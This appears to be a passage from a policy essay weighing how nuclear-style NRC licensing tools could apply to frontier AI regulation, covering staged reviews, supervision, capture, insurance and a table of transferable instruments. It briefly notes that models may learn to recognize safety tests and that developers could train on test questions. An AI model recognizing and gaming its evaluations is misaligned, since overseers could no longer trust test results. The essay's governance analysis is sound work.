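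An American version with compulsory approvals would need a new law. Mark and Scher think that courts would probably accept such approvals under the First Amendment, but that Congress would first have to give an agency clear authority. They also want the law to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins.

Developers will be more open with a regulator that commits in writing to accept an approved method unless it has stated grounds to reopen the question. This commitment matters even when contact is voluntary, as Anthropic learned when its government testing did not protect Fable 5. It can be narrow, as it is in a topical report, but without it a developer gains little by disclosing a problem early.

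### There is no agreed pass mark

NRC staff can compare a calculated radiation dose with a limit of 25 rem. Aviation rules can be as exact. Salvador cites a rule that a twin-engine airliner must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2% once it is 400 feet above the runway. No comparable rule defines how good at hacking an AI model may be before its developer must restrict it. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission expected outside evaluators to use inconsistent methods at first because the field was still developing.

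The NRC once lacked criteria for sodium-cooled reactors and developed them by reviewing designs, which supporters can cite as a precedent for AI. But NRC staff could ask whether a sodium-cooled reactor was about as safe as a water-cooled one. AI regulators have no reference model that everyone accepts as safe enough. They could compare a new model with the tools attackers already have, but they would still have to decide how much additional risk to accept.

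Writing more precise rules would not solve this by itself. Salvador wants specific requirements that testers can check, but warns that a very specific list could miss something important while giving an illusion of safety. For now, this objection is a good reason for regulators to comment on many safety questions and approve only a few methods. An approved hacking test can show that a model scored 52%, but not whether that score is acceptable.

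### Reviews can take longer than training runs

NRC staff can take months to comment on a white paper and more than a year to review a topical report. The model in the illustration finished pre-training in 100 days. An agency working at the NRC's pace would often deliver its findings after the developer had moved on to the next model.

The best remedy is to approve methods between training runs and reuse them, as NuScale reused its approved methods for the larger module. Salvador also suggests that the regulator and developer use the months of training to agree on the final tests. The regulator would then have much less to do at each set point, because both sides would already know what each result meant.

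Delays during training could be expensive. In 2024 Salvador cited a forecast that a single model could cost $1 billion to train by 2027. If that run lasted 100 days, each day would cost about $10 million. A two-week pause could waste up to $140 million, although the company might find other work for some of the chips. A regulator that reviewed results during training would have to respond within days.

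A staged review would also need a rule for when the regulator misses its deadline. OpenAI has proposed compulsory testing by CAISI before release, but would let the developer release the model if CAISI did not finish in time. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that this requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up. Making the developer wait instead would let an understaffed agency hold back safe models. A reasonable compromise would be to allow limited internal use under strong isolation after the deadline, but make the developer wait for the review to finish before giving the model wider access.

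Rules take even longer to change than reviews do. Mark and Scher warn that ordinary administrative procedure may not keep up with AI, so any new law should set the developer's duties and leave the details of individual tests to guidance.

### Capture and leaks

Reviewers who work with a company for months may start to see problems the way the company does, and may hope to work there. They may also be reluctant to admit that a test they approved has missed something. The NRC limits this reluctance by refusing to choose between a developer's options and by having the ACRS check the staff's work.

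An AI regulator could use both safeguards. It could also move reviewers between companies every few years and make them wait before taking a job with a company they had reviewed. These rules would make recruitment harder, because AI companies can pay far more than governments.

The regulator would also be an attractive target for spies. It could reduce this risk by examining the most sensitive material at the developer's offices and never holding its own copy of a model. The tests would need to be kept secret too, because a developer could train a model on the questions, and a detailed test of knowledge about biological weapons might help someone build one. The public would therefore see even less of these reviews than it sees of the NRC's.

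### The main rival: continuous supervision

Bank supervisors monitor the whole company continuously instead of waiting for it to submit a new product. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes the same for AI. A company would have to accept supervision before it could legally train a model above a certain computing threshold. Officials could then read internal documents, interview employees, observe meetings and ask for more tests. At first they might only spread good practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes or revoke a license.

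Such supervision takes many people per company. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 staff to each of the eight most important bank holding companies. At that rate, supervising five AI developers would take 75 to 100 people. Even one such team would be far larger than the one METR had at Anthropic.

Supervision has an important advantage over staged review because AI risks do not appear only at planned points in a model's development. A company may give an old model access to a new tool, or let a safeguard lapse, as Anthropic did with its biological weapons filters. A review before training could not have caught that failure, but a supervisor who regularly asked for evidence that the filters were running might have. Wills also expects supervisors to find out about internal models and how developers use them.

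The drawback is that supervisors have a lot of discretion. Wills acknowledges that they may act arbitrarily, defer too much to the industry or block useful products, and that companies may not know how to comply. Much of the work is also confidential, so outsiders would find it hard to detect these problems. Bank supervisors had close access to large banks before the 2008 financial crisis and still failed to prevent it. Critics later blamed them for looking at each bank separately and missing the risks that connected the banks.

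Staged review limits the regulator's discretion better than on-site inspection does, because the regulator has to write down what it accepts and under what conditions. The NRC does both. It reviews designs before construction and stations inspectors at operating plants. An AI regulator could likewise assign a permanent team to each company and issue written approvals for the few test methods that are ready for them. This would also fit the proposal in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) that laws cover large developers rather than particular models or uses.

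### The case for lighter rules

Others think governments know too little about AI to write detailed rules. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that favors market solutions, argues that detailed requirements often do more harm than good when regulators have limited information about a new technology. A government that waits can learn more, then choose a better rule or find that it does not need one.

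This is a good argument against fixing limits on a model's abilities too soon, but a weaker one against early contact, which is one way for a government to get the information it lacks. The direct cost would also be small. Kairos spent about $1 million a year on its early contact with the NRC, a thousandth of the cost of a $1 billion training run. Delays and the risk of leaks would be more serious problems. Critics can also expect a voluntary program to become compulsory in practice, as GAO found at the NRC.

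Insurance could replace some government review. In an essay, Reddy describes how American reactor owners must buy the maximum available private insurance and pay extra premiums if any of them has a major accident, so each owner has a financial interest in the others' safety. The insurers also send engineers to inspect the plants. But Reddy thinks AI is not ready for this. Reactor designs stay fairly stable and insurers can learn from past incidents, whereas AI systems change quickly and nobody knows how often they might cause a catastrophe. It can also be hard to prove that a model caused a given harm. Insurers would first need standard tests to tell careful developers from careless ones, so they might benefit from a regulator that reviewed test methods.

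### Which of the NRC's instruments could transfer

| NRC instrument | Does it transfer? | Use in AI, or reason against |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement plan | Yes | The developer files it before training and updates it when plans change. |
| White paper | Yes | The regulator comments on a proposed test or safeguard without committing itself. |
| Audit | Yes | Reviewers examine test records, logs and security at the developer's offices. |
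| Early site permit | Yes | The regulator approves a data center's security before the developer decides which model to train there. |
| Regulatory gap analysis | Where binding rules exist | The Commission suggests one for companies that did not sign its code of practice. They would compare their own measures with the code's. |
| Topical report | With changes | Approval of a test expires after about a year, and the regulator keeps some of the test tasks secret. |
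| Readiness assessment | With changes | Reviewers check working safeguards before internal use, instead of a draft application. |
| ITAAC and design acceptance criteria | With changes | The developer commits itself to measurable safeguards and to a response for each range of test scores. |
| ACRS | With changes | Independent experts with security clearances review the regulator's most important findings. |
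| Construction permit | Only with a new law | The regulator permits training without approving the model. |
| PRA | Not yet | Analysts have too little failure data to calculate the chance of a catastrophe. |
| Combined license | No | The regulator would have to approve a model's use before anyone knew what it could do. |
| Standard design approval and design certification | No | They last 15 and 40 years, far longer than anyone uses a frontier model, and cover a design that is essentially complete. |

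The early site permit would work well for AI, because a regulator can judge a data center's defenses against theft separately from the model. Salvador would let regulators certify a data center in advance for models up to a certain level of risk, based on how capable an attacker it could resist. A developer could then use the approval for several models, as long as the data center's security kept up with attackers' abilities.

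Topical reports would need the most careful changes. The NRC can rely on an approved heat transfer formula for years because the physics doesn't change, but a hacking test can lose its value within months if its tasks leak, models learn to recognize it, or every new model gets a perfect score. The developer would have to show before each use that the test still works, for instance by rerunning it on a model with known abilities.

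If Congress required permission to train, the NRC's construction permit would be a better starting point than certification. A construction permit lets a company build but does not approve the safety of any design feature unless the applicant specifically requests it. A training permit could likewise confirm that the developer had adequate security, approved tests and a plan for bad results, and postpone every decision about using the model until reviewers had seen what it could do.
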